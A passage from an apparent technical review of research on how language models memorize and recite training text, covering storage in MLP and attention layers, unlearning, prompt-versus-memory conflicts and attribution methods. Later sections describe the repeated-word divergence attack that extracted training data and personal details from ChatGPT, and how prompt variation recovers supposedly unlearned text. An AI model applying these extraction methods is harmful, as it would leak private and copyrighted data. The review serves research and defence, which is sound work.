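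Many recited tokens did not depend on the prompt, and later tokens were less likely to depend on it. Some depended instead on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket does on its opening bracket or an object does on its verb. No single state in the prompt encoded the whole passage. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed similar patterns. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model memorizes some tokens and fills in the others by ordinary prediction.

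After a model has recited 20 tokens, it can use them as a cue and may no longer need the original prompt. A later token can then come from the weights even if nothing in the prompt affects it.

The control model gives better evidence of gap-filling. It had never seen the passages, yet it correctly predicted about 25 percent of 2,000 tokens that the other model recited. The remaining three quarters did need the extra training. To find out which parts of the model had changed, the researchers moved internal states from the trained model into the control. For each layer they calculated

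R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Each p is the share of cases where the control produces the next memorized token. For p_out, the control receives the output of the trained model's layer. For p_in, it receives only that layer's input and computes the output with its own weights. For p_none, it receives neither. If these shares were 60, 40 and 10 percent, R would be (40 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 0.6, meaning that the control's own layer produces 60 percent of the effect of the trained layer's output without having learned the passage.

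R was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP layers. It was about 0.3 for MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, and the researchers think those layers likely store memorized information. So even the evidence for the distributed view suggests some concentration in the lower layers, as Stoehr and colleagues had found. But no single-layer patch regularly got the control to produce even four memorized tokens in a row.

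A model can recite a passage even when the prompt doesn't exactly match the training text. Pythia 6.9B continued the opening of *Harry Potter* with "perfectly normal, thank you very much" even after Huang and colleagues changed the family to the Slytherins at number twenty-one. But changing "proud to say" to "glad to say" stopped it. A simple induction head matches exact tokens, so the model's tolerance for some changes suggests that it finds the passage by a more abstract description than copying requires.

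### Trying to cut a passage out

The two views make different predictions about unlearning, which is further training to make a model forget a text. Huang and colleagues repeated the method of changing 0.1 percent of the weights in GPT-Neo 125M and then varied the prompts. The model reproduced an average of 23 of the 50 memorized tokens with the original prompt, 36 with the best of many longer or shorter prompts, and 34 with the best of many prompts that had one word replaced by a similar one. Across this method and a version that changes all the weights, varying the prompts raised the share of fully extractable passages from 22 to 56 percent.

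After one attempt to make a model unlearn a California court notice, the model could no longer continue the notice correctly from the prompt used for unlearning. When given about a dozen more words of the notice, it recited the rest perfectly. The text was still in the weights, and the training had mainly blocked one way of retrieving it.

Trying about a thousand prompts and keeping the best result is the right test for privacy, since an attacker can do the same, though it is bound to give a higher figure than trying one. The result also fits Lasy and colleagues' idea of a trigger separate from the stored text, so the two views are closer than they first appear. Particular weights can strongly affect whether a prompt starts a recitation, even if the information needed to finish it is spread through the model.

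### Storage in MLP layers and access through attention

In another experiment relevant to what recall shares with copying, Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data of the 160-million-parameter model as before, but let training change only some of the weights. When they froze the attention heads and let the MLP layers change, the model memorized stretches of 40 tokens on average, about 80 percent of the length it memorized when all the weights could change. The heads had not adapted to these passages, so the model must have recalled them using attention it had learned from ordinary text.

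Huang and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorization, because the model didn't memorize comparably well when only its attention heads were trained. That comparison is uneven, since the heads contain 17 percent of the model's weights and the MLP layers contain 35 percent. The 80 percent figure also comes from passages that appeared once in every 10,000 training examples. When passages appeared once in every 50,000 examples, training only the MLP layers produced no verbatim memorization either, so adapting the attention heads may matter more when the model sees a passage less often.

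Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested the same division of labour in small models trained on strings of 100 random bits, which a model can't fill in from general knowledge of grammar or meaning. Their most informative models had a single layer of attention followed by an MLP. They trained these models on one set of strings and then on another, after which the models had forgotten the first set. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance. The MLP had therefore stored at least some of the information, and the model could still recall it using attention trained on other strings.

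Attention was also necessary, since models with their attention weights set to zero throughout training failed to learn the strings. A simple classifier using the attention output was more than 80 percent accurate at identifying which of 1,000 new strings a model was processing. Its accuracy was well under 50 percent when it used the MLP output instead. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention conveys the identity of the string and the MLP uses it to retrieve the next bit.

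Nguyen and colleagues also found that a model memorized new strings faster after practice, and that their largest one-layer model memorized some strings after seeing them once. This conflicts less with Huang and colleagues' result than it seems to, because 100 random bits hold about as much information as six random tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, at 16 bits per token. Pythia reproduced about five tokens of a shuffled passage after one exposure. Nguyen and colleagues also used a looser standard than exact recitation, counting a string as memorized once the model got 90 percent of its bits right.

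The standard induction circuit needs attention heads in two layers, so these one-layer models must have recalled their strings without it. Their heads attended to the same few positions in every string and didn't search for an earlier match. This works only because every string begins at the same place. Passages in ordinary text begin at different places, so a language model would have to identify them in some other way, perhaps by their rare words.

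### Attention patterns and disabled blocks

If attention's role in recall is to find a passage and pass on its identity, its pattern should differ from the pattern in copying. Dentan and colleagues trained networks to classify memorized text from pictures of attention weights, then examined which parts of the pictures the networks relied on. For text that Pythia 12B could guess from its prompt, the lower layers mattered most, and they showed the diagonal lines typical of copying. For other memorized text, the last layers mattered most, and attention there went mainly to the few preceding tokens. The patterns do differ, but the study doesn't establish what they do, because the researchers didn't disable any part of the model.

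Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled attention one layer at a time in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models. They made each position attend only to itself, which stopped the layer from moving information between tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged. Disabling attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers greatly reduced recitation with little effect on tests of reasoning and language. Disabling it in the early layers stopped recitation because the model could no longer write coherent text. Larger models lost less of their memorized text when attention was disabled in a late layer.

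Menta and colleagues explain the difference between early and late layers with a bound on how much disabling a layer can change its output for the last token:

‖change‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − α) + error

W is a linear approximation of the MLP layer, M is the largest difference between the last token's state and that of any other token, and α is the share of attention that the last token already gave to itself. If α is close to 1, disabling the layer changes little. Changes in an early layer can also grow as they pass through later ones. The formula gives only an upper bound on the effect, so the conclusions rest mainly on the experiments.

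They take the results as evidence that memorization stems mainly from attention in the later layers. A simpler explanation is that exact recitation breaks easily. If disabling a layer changed the model's top choice at just 2 percent of positions, most 50-token recitals would fail, while multiple-choice scores might hardly change. Copying a random string of the same length would have been a fairer comparison, because one wrong token also makes the copy fail. They did not run that comparison or test MLP layers. Their result is therefore compatible with the information being stored in the MLP layers, with late attention helping to turn it into exact words.

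Dentan and colleagues think their categories explain why Stoehr and colleagues found memorization in the lower layers while Menta and colleagues found it in the upper ones. The paragraphs Stoehr and colleagues studied included a lot of code, which a model can partly complete by using its lower layers to copy from the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues also found signs of storage in the lower layers after screening their prompts for copying. The lower layers may instead identify the passage and the upper layers produce its wording.

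Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, propose a two-stage account of this kind. They disabled attention heads one at a time in models from several families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and measured how far each model's output departed from the memorized text. In the two models they examined most closely, the heads that mattered for many kinds of text were mostly in the early and middle layers. About 1.4 percent of heads in OLMo 3 32B ranked in the top fifth by importance for every kind of text, but no heads in Pythia 12B did.

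The important heads in OLMo 3 32B were almost identical for two passages of the same kind, such as two pieces of code, but overlapped by only 22 percent for passages of different kinds, compared with 11 percent by chance. Some of the heads that matter for only one kind of passage may well be copying heads, since three quarters of the sequences Pythia 12B memorized were code or other highly structured text, where names in the prompt keep recurring. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, sharply reduced recitation by removing either of two different sets of heads, which also suggests that attention's contribution is spread across many heads.

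### The untested role of induction heads

None of these studies disabled induction heads and then measured recall from the weights in the same model, and nobody else appears to have done so. Bajaj and colleagues disabled 50 induction heads in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B while it copied lists of letters. The probability of the correct next letter fell from 0.98 to 0.28, compared with 0.90 when they disabled 50 random heads. They did not test whether the model could still recite anything it had memorized. Chen and colleagues measured recitation but did not identify which of the important heads also copy.

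It is therefore reasonable to think that MLP layers store much of the memorized text and that recall reuses attention heads learned from ordinary text, but nobody knows whether those heads include induction heads. Induction heads could contribute to a long recitation even if they don't help retrieve the passage, because the model can use them to copy names and phrases that recur. Testing on passages without such repetition would rule out this kind of copying.

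The most detailed evidence also comes from the smallest models. The work on individual connections used a model with 125 million parameters, and the frozen-attention experiment used one with 160 million. Huang and colleagues checked their results on prompt dependence in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Menta and colleagues disabled attention layers in models with up to 12 billion, and only Chen and colleagues studied a model as large as 32 billion. All of these are open models with public training data. Nobody has done comparable experiments on the much larger commercial models that most people use.

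## Experiments that set the prompt against the weights

Researchers can test whether a model is using its prompt or its weights by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" has copied from the prompt, and one that answers "Warsaw" has recalled what it learned in training. The researchers can then change one component at a time and see whether the answer switches.

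### Competing capital cities

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested Pythia and GPT-2 models on 62,992 prompts that paired 248 countries and territories with other places' capitals. The more often a country's name appeared in Pythia's training data, the more often the model gave its real capital. The models also copied the city in the prompt more readily when it was obscure, such as Palikir, than when it was famous, such as Beijing. Larger models recalled the real capital more often and copied less, and this change began with the countries named most often in the training data.

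To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues measured how much more each of the 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B added to the score of "London" than to that of "Warsaw". One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the memorized capital, and one in layer 19 favoured the capital in the prompt.

Multiplying the output of the layer-15 head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that came from the prompt from 26 to 86 percent and cut the share that was memorized from 43 to 4 percent. Amplifying the same head raised the memorized share only to 50 percent.

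A negative multiplier makes a head subtract whatever it would have added, which is a stronger change than switching it off. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that the model normally depends on it so heavily. The head might also only be suppressing copying, since a head that lowered "London" would get the same kind of score as one that raised "Warsaw".

The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so it isn't a general memory head. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, the model gave fewer memorized answers, but it also gave fewer answers from the prompt and more that matched neither.

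### Steering models towards copying or recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for a more general control. They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. For the question of which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica), one sentence states that the ridge is in the Americas, and the other mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. Models tend to copy from the first kind of sentence and to ignore the second. Using 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact, the researchers averaged the model's internal states for each kind and took the difference:

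v = mean(h | irrelevant sentence) − mean(h | relevant sentence)

h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the state at a chosen token and layer, and the size of α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards recall, and a negative one pushes it towards copying.

The experiments tested Gemma 2 2B, T5Gemma 2B and OLMo 2 1B on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and EntityQuestions. When the prompt confidently stated a false answer, Gemma almost never gave the true one. With α at +30 in an early layer, it gave the true answer to as many as 66 percent of the PopQA questions. When the prompt mentioned the false answer only vaguely, an α of −3 in a middle layer made Gemma copy it in up to 34 percent of cases. The effects were weaker in OLMo, at 25 and 15 percent.

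Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, even though their success rates were higher for recall. They call copying easier because it needed a tenth of the scaling, hardly affected fluency, and worked at any of the three positions they tried. Recall worked only when they changed the state at the false answer, and it caused sharp rises in perplexity.

The difference in scaling is hard to interpret. The researchers calculated a separate vector for each layer, and the best layers for the two directions were different, so +30 and −3 don't multiply the same quantity. The push towards recall also had to overcome a confident false statement, while the push towards copying worked against a vague mention. The prompt also included an instruction to copy the answer from the context if it was there.

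*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) made a more even comparison with two newer models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers pushed equally hard in both directions, at every layer, and each time the prompt's instructions favoured the opposite source. Pushing towards the document switched 85 percent of OLMo's answers and 73 percent of Qwen's, while pushing towards memory switched 71 and 51 percent. In OLMo, a push in a random direction also switched 24 percent of answers towards the document, which could account for the gap between its two figures. Random pushes had very little effect in Qwen, so its gap is better evidence that copying is easier to induce.

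A likely reason is that a model can copy a word from the prompt just by attending to it, but blocking that attention doesn't supply the right answer. When Farahani and colleagues steered Gemma at the subject of the question or at the last token, it copied much less but didn't recall the true answer. When they steered it at the false answer, attention to that word fell in later layers, attention to the subject rose, and the true answer became more probable than the false one. The MLP layers' contribution to the true answer rose only slightly.

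### Memorized passages with other text in the prompt

Some developers hope that adding retrieved documents to the prompt will make models recite less, so it matters whether the prompt can also override a memorized passage. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) sampled 50,000 passages at random from the web pages in the Pile. They gave three chat models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 32, as in probabilistic extraction. They did this with nothing before the passage, with the most closely related document from a collection of about 68,000, and with the least related one.

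They call a passage exposed if

log P(next 32 tokens | added text, beginning of the passage) > −16

This threshold is very low. A log-probability of −16 is a probability of about one in nine million, so somebody would need about six million attempts for an even chance of seeing the passage. Satvaty and colleagues consider that realistic for an automated attack, and they chose a permissive threshold to study borderline cases. An "exposed" passage may still be unlikely to appear in ordinary use. Even the strictest threshold they tried, −10, corresponds to a probability of one in 22,000.

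| Model | Tokens given | Exposed with nothing added | Still exposed after a related document | Newly exposed after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 88 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 635 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 65 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 560 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 37 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 555 | 12 |

*Passages out of about 49,300. The last two columns follow from the totals and overlaps that Satvaty and colleagues report.*

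Most exposed passages stayed exposed whatever came before them, and this stable group grew as the models received more of the passage. Most passages that changed status were close to the threshold. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that added text suppresses more passages than it exposes. That is true of Llama and OLMo with 32 tokens, but with 128 tokens the related document exposed more passages than it suppressed in both models. Falcon's total with 32 tokens didn't change, because the added text suppressed seven passages and exposed seven others.

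Some individual changes were large. Llama's probability of continuing Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" exactly from its first lines was about one in 1.7 billion. It rose to about one in 6,700 after a document that included a question about a word for somebody who loves silence. The probability of some standard text from a business directory fell from 6 percent to practically zero after a question about statistics.

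Other newly exposed passages look like copying. In one, the prompt contains an entire forum post about a computer game and the start of a second copy, which the model can finish by copying the first. Another is a numbered list of empty objects from a PDF file. Satvaty and colleagues didn't filter out such prompts, so it isn't clear how many of the changes involved recall from the weights.

The experiment also differs from the tests with capital cities because the added document contains no alternative wording of the passage for the model to copy. The document may still interfere with recall or cue a topic. The results therefore show how well the model recalls the passage when the prompt contains other text, but not whether it follows the prompt or its training data when the two conflict.

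The researchers also ran these chat models without the usual chat formatting. Adding the formatting placed a marker that opens the model's turn between the beginning of the passage and its continuation. Measured memorization fell sharply in all three models, much more than with any added document. The size of the core may therefore be quite different in a finished chatbot.

### Detecting the source of an output

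In ordinary use, nobody arranges for the prompt and the weights to disagree. A system that needed to know where an answer came from would have to detect the source in some other way, and the most obvious is to remove a sentence from the prompt and see how much the probability of the answer falls:

effect = log P(answer | sentence, question) − log P(answer | question)

This comparison fails when the model can already produce the answer from its weights. If the answer's probability is 0.98 with the sentence in the prompt and 0.95 without it, the difference is only 0.03, whether or not the model copied the answer from the sentence.

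Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods that score parts of a prompt in broadly this way. They trained three models further on one collection of cybersecurity texts and withheld another. They then gave the models 1,987 questions, each with a document that mixed passages from both collections. The best method identified which collection a passage came from 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test is somewhat unfair, because the methods don't normally produce such labels and Trinh and colleagues had to devise rules for converting the scores. But better rules couldn't fix the underlying problem, which is that a model can still draw on a sentence it learned in training after that sentence is removed from the prompt.

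Other methods use measurements from inside the model. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the risk that an answer based on a retrieved document contains a hallucination, meaning a statement that the document contradicts or doesn't support. It measures how closely the generated text resembles the parts of the document that copying heads attend to, and how much the later MLP layers change the model's prediction. The risk score is a weighted difference between the two measurements.

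They tested the method on two datasets with three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The AUC, which is the chance that a hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a sound one, was between 0.73 and 0.82 on one dataset and between 0.67 and 0.84 on the other. Guessing would give 0.5. These results are moderately good, but detecting hallucination is different from detecting recall, because a model can recite from its weights a true sentence that the document also supports. The method also treats a large contribution from the MLP layers as a sign of memory, although Wang found that MLP units contribute to copying random strings.

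In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained classifiers to recognize whether a model was drawing on the prompt or on its weights. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested which ones each model had already learned. They deleted those names from the passages, so the model had to recall them, and left the others in, so it had to copy them. Classifiers that combined the model's internal states from several layers reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording alone explains a small part of the performance.

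The scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.81 when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training. In another test, the researchers put an answer the model had learned into an unrelated passage, where there was no reason to copy it, and the score was 0.72. The classifier may therefore partly detect whether the answer is in the prompt, rather than whether the model copied it. When a relevant passage contained an answer that the model had also learned, the classifier attributed 87 percent of answers to the prompt. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models tend to use the prompt over their training, but a classifier that only detected the answer's presence in the prompt would give a similar result.

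The study closest to the problem of memorized passages is *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026). It compared each model's internal states with and without a 128-token Wikipedia passage in the prompt. In nine models, the differences distinguished passages that were probably in the training data from newer ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. Measures based only on the probability of the text reached at most 0.60.

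However, the older passages came from before March 2017 and the newer ones from after February 2018, so a classifier could succeed partly by recognizing their age. On another benchmark, where both groups come from the Wikipedia part of the Pile, the method did no better than chance. The paper attributes this to differences in where the texts came from, but the result could equally be due to the lack of an age difference, or to the models having trained on both groups. *The Attribution Blind Spot* warns that the method can't certify the source of a single output, because a model may read a passage from the prompt even if it has also memorized it.

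Researchers can also ask the model which source it used. Afendulev and colleagues had four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer a factual question with a one-sentence document in the prompt, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Before asking the second question, they edited the internal states that the model keeps for earlier tokens. The reply never changed when they replaced the document's states, but it always changed when they replaced the states of the first question and its answer with those from another run, even though the words were identical. After this second replacement, a model that had answered "Paris" without a helpful document would report that it had used one.

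So the reply depends on a trace that the model left while answering, and isn't a fresh judgement about the document. It is less clear what the trace records. When the document states that Paris is the capital of France, the models report that they used the document, although they could also answer from their training. The trace might show only that a relevant document was available. Such a report would be of little use for detecting recited text, because the difficult cases are those in which both sources are available.

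### From one-word answers to passages

Some of these findings probably apply to whole passages. Common facts are harder for a false prompt to override, and passages are harder to disturb when the model has seen more of their beginning. Both findings fit the idea that the prompt matters less when recall is strong. Attention to earlier words probably also competes with recall at each token of a passage, since the model predicts a passage the same way it predicts a short answer.

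The specific components are much less likely to generalize, since the layer-15 head that controlled answers about capital cities didn't even work for other kinds of fact.

Because a model can switch between recall and copying within one passage, a detector would have to judge each token separately. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers that work on names, and they report that the method struggles with text that has no clear name to focus on. Steering is also riskier with passages, since a slight loss of fluency that wouldn't matter in a one-word answer could spoil an exact quotation.

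Making a model rely more on its prompt may do little to prevent recitation. In the tests with facts, the prompt contained another answer for the model to copy. A prompt that contains only the beginning of a novel offers no alternative continuation, so more attention to it could even strengthen the cue to recite the rest.

None of these studies tested a direct conflict between the prompt and a long memorized passage, though such a test would be simple. Researchers could put a memorized passage in the prompt with a few words changed, ask the model to repeat it exactly, and check whether it produced the changed or the original wording in each place. Making the same kinds of changes to a passage published after training would show how often the model corrects odd wording without having memorized the original.

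## The repeated-word failure that releases training data

In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word over and over. It did so for a while, then drifted into unrelated text, including training data that matched web pages word for word. Later work traced the drift to a circuit other than induction heads, even though the drift began during a copying task. That work has not explained why a model that drifts this way recites training data.

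### What ChatGPT released

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls the drift "divergence". The researchers spent about $200 on queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), raised the count to 27,171. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. The model also produced paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's "The Raven" and a bitcoin address, a random string that no model could guess. None of this was in the prompt, so it had to come from the weights.

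OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers built a substitute from four public collections, totaling nine terabytes of text. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. To choose that length, they compared recent news articles with older training data and found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. They then doubled the figure to be safe. Their count is probably too low, because the substitute doesn't contain everything OpenAI used. They searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, but only 70 were in the substitute.

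They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information. About 17 percent contained real details that the model had memorized, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

The same model had seemed unusually safe in normal use. When the researchers prompted it with random snippets of Wikipedia, only 0.02 percent of its output tokens belonged to a matching passage. The repeated-word request raised that rate about 150-fold, to roughly 3 percent.

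The researchers then took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the chatbot all but the last 50 tokens of each. It supplied the missing tokens exactly in only 3.5 percent of cases, while a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation did so in 75 percent. The chatbot had therefore memorized much text that an ordinary completion test would have missed, and training it to converse had mostly hidden that text.

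Nasr and colleagues found the problem on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and gave the company 90 days to fix it before publishing. OpenAI worked with them on a fix. In early December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as a violation of its terms of service. Chakravarti (2023) tried one for *ChatGPT will take serious offense* and got an error message, although OpenAI's written rules didn't specifically forbid such requests. The 2025 version of the study confirms that this attack no longer works but warns that divergence in general remains a problem.

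### How a repeated word passes for the start of a text

The explanation starts with attention sinks, the tendency of many attention heads to put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. A head has to attend to something, even when no earlier token is relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two views of the sink's purpose. One is that it serves as a null position for heads when no other token is useful, and the other is that the model stores information there for later use.

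Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out how Llama 2 7B creates its sink:

1. The first attention layer marks the opening token. Heads in this layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The opening token has nothing before it and the model can't look ahead, so it can only attend to itself. This leaves its state clearly different from the others.
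2. Two neurons in the MLP of the next layer respond to the mark and add very large numbers to that state.
3. Heads in later layers give the enlarged state a large share of their attention.

The first step detects that a token has only itself to attend to, rather than detecting the token's position. A long run of one word produces nearly the same result, because each repeat attends mostly to identical copies of itself, and the average of identical copies is the same as a single copy. The first layer therefore marks the repeats as opening tokens, and the two neurons enlarge the repeats' states too. When Yona and colleagues switched off those neurons, the enlarged states shrank for both the real opening token and the repeats, which is good evidence that both depend on the same circuit.

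They also proved a general version of this. Take a prompt with a fixed number of tokens followed by n repeats of one token. As n grows without limit, the model's state at the last repeat approaches the state it would have if that token were the entire text. The main reason is that the repeats gradually take attention away from the rest of the prompt. For a single head, the share left for k earlier tokens is at most

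k · exp(c) / (k · exp(c) + n)

where c is the largest possible lead of an earlier token's score over a repeated token's. The scores are bounded, so c can't keep growing with n. If k is 10 and c is 2, the earlier tokens can hold up to 60 percent of the attention after 50 repeats, but at most 7 percent after 1,000 and 2 percent after 4,000.

The theorem doesn't indicate how many repeats a real model needs, and the number varies widely.

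| Model | Repeats needed to form a sink | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

*From Yona and colleagues.*

This account could explain why Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT diverged only when the repeated word was a single token. In the sibling model, the probability of another repeat fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent after about 250 repeats of a single-token word. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent after several thousand repeats. A two-token word gives each head two different things to average, so the result never looks like a single token on its own. But outside researchers can't inspect these OpenAI models, so nobody has confirmed that they contain the same circuit.

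The details also vary by model and word. Some words never formed sinks in Llama 2, and Yona and colleagues found the first-layer behaviour described above only in that model.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the central idea more directly by forcing the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads that used this token as a sink rose from under 1 percent to 84 percent in Llama 2 7B, but only from 4 to 15 percent in Mistral 7B. The researchers also used texts made of 64 identical tokens, with no special marker at the start. In Llama 3.2 3B, these texts produced an enlarged state at every position, but a single different token near the beginning prevented this at the positions after it. That fits the theorem, since about 60 repeats are probably too few to outweigh a different token. The effect was consistent in three of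 the five models, but it was weaker and depended more on the choice of words in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B.

### From drifting to reciting

None of this explains why the text after the drift should come from the training data, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that this remains unclear. Their main example of leakage comes from Pythia 12B, which responded to a repeated word with a paragraph about preparing a digital model for 3D printing. They matched it to a web page in the training data that explains the same process in different words. The paragraph is at best a paraphrase that any model able to explain 3D printing could have written, and it would fail the 50-token test by a wide margin.

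Wider evidence suggests that divergence alone releases very little training data. All 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested diverged, but the two Pythia models diverged into memorized text in less than 0.05 percent of cases, and Llama 65B in less than 0.14 percent. These models seem to release more when working normally. When the prompts were random snippets of Wikipedia, about 0.5 percent of the tokens from Pythia 6.9B and 0.8 percent of those from Llama 65B belonged to matching passages. The two sets of figures use different units, but they provide no evidence that a sink makes a model recite training data.

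The 2023 paper suggests that the repeated word acts as a reset. Developers usually join many documents for training, with a marker between them, so a model learns to ignore everything before the marker and start over. In Llama 7B, the attention queries of the repeated tokens came to resemble the marker's query at the start of a text. A model that starts over without a topic writes something like a random web document, and a small part of such output is usually memorized, as Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found when they let models write without a prompt. But Llama 7B also diverged without emitting training text, so a reset alone can't be enough to release it.

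For ChatGPT, a reset would also have removed the conversational behavior that kept it from reciting memorized text. Nasr and colleagues got a similar release without any repeated words by training GPT-3.5 further to continue text instead of conversing. The share of its outputs containing memorized text rose from 0.3 percent to between 10 and 24 percent, depending on the examples used. The model can therefore recite memorized text without an attention sink.

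Losing those habits doesn't fully explain why training data appears. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was also a chatbot, and it diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts. But only 0.35 percent of the tokens in those divergent outputs matched training text, and the matches came from just 23 documents. GPT-3.5 may have memorized more. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained it on the same data many times.

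### The neuron patch

Knowing the circuit allowed Yona and colleagues to make a narrow repair. They record a sink neuron's activity at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, and hold the neuron at that level for every later token. The first token keeps its sink, which the model needs to produce fluent text, but repeated words can no longer form new sinks.

They checked the patch on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral. The changes in score ranged from −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points. They call these changes negligible, which seems fair for the Llama models. But Mistral's score fell on all five tests, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the patch may have made that model slightly worse.

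The patch has an advantage over a filter for repeated words because, in Llama 2, different words that the same first-layer head handles can also produce enlarged states, which the filter would miss. But Yona and colleagues showed only a few sample outputs as evidence that the patch works, and did not measure how much training text the models released before and after it. The patch also does not remove anything from the weights, unlike protections that change what a model memorizes.

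Newer designs may make the patch unnecessary. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that developers can suppress either the enlarged states or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. Another design puts a gate on each head's output, so a head can contribute nothing without needing a sink. Neither line of work has tested whether such models still drift when they repeat a word.

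### Induction heads and the opposite failure

In a long run of one word, the same word follows each earlier occurrence. Induction heads promote the token that followed earlier occurrences, so they should keep the repetition going, and the drift happens despite them. The circuit in Llama 2 consists of first-layer heads and MLP neurons, none of which search for an earlier match.

The sinks may still stop induction heads from working. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that the enlarged states become almost constant once the model rescales them for the next layer, so they carry little information about the particular token. An induction head that attended to a repeated word with such a state might have almost nothing to copy. This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which examined induction heads during the drift.

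When induction heads do dominate, a model gets stuck repeating itself. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, asked chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token a set number of times, up to 512. Past a certain target, the models far overshot it and seemed unable to stop. The researchers used activation patching to measure each head's influence on the prediction, then calculated

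τ = (total influence of induction heads) / (total influence of all heads)

They counted the top 2 percent of heads on a copying test as induction heads and chose 0.65 as the level of τ at which these heads dominate. In Qwen2.5 7B, τ rose sharply during runaway repetition and stayed fairly low on ordinary tasks.

They then weakened the induction heads increasingly as the output grew, dividing their contribution by log(t + 2) at step t, which leaves about a sixth of it by step 500. The runaway repetition stopped, and perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25, so the heads were at least helping to sustain the loop. The paper's claim that the model could then count accurately up to 512 is doubtful, because its own comparison of methods lists about 119 repeats for that target.

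Weakening these heads can also harm the model's performance. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) removed the strongest induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Removing one made little difference, but removing three or more nearly destroyed the model's ability to recognize simple letter patterns from examples in the prompt. Switching off certain MLP neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition with much less damage.

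The two failures may occur in the same model at different lengths. Llama 3 8B got stuck when Wang and colleagues asked for at most 512 repeats, while Yona and colleagues needed about 4,000 repeats to form a sink in it. Induction heads could therefore trap a model in a loop at first, with the model drifting out only much later, though nobody has followed one model through both stages. Copying can also resume after the drift. In one example from Yona and colleagues, Llama 1 stopped repeating the word, wrote a few sentences of an essay on the United States in the 19th century, and then began repeating those sentences.

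## Extraction tests on open and commercial models

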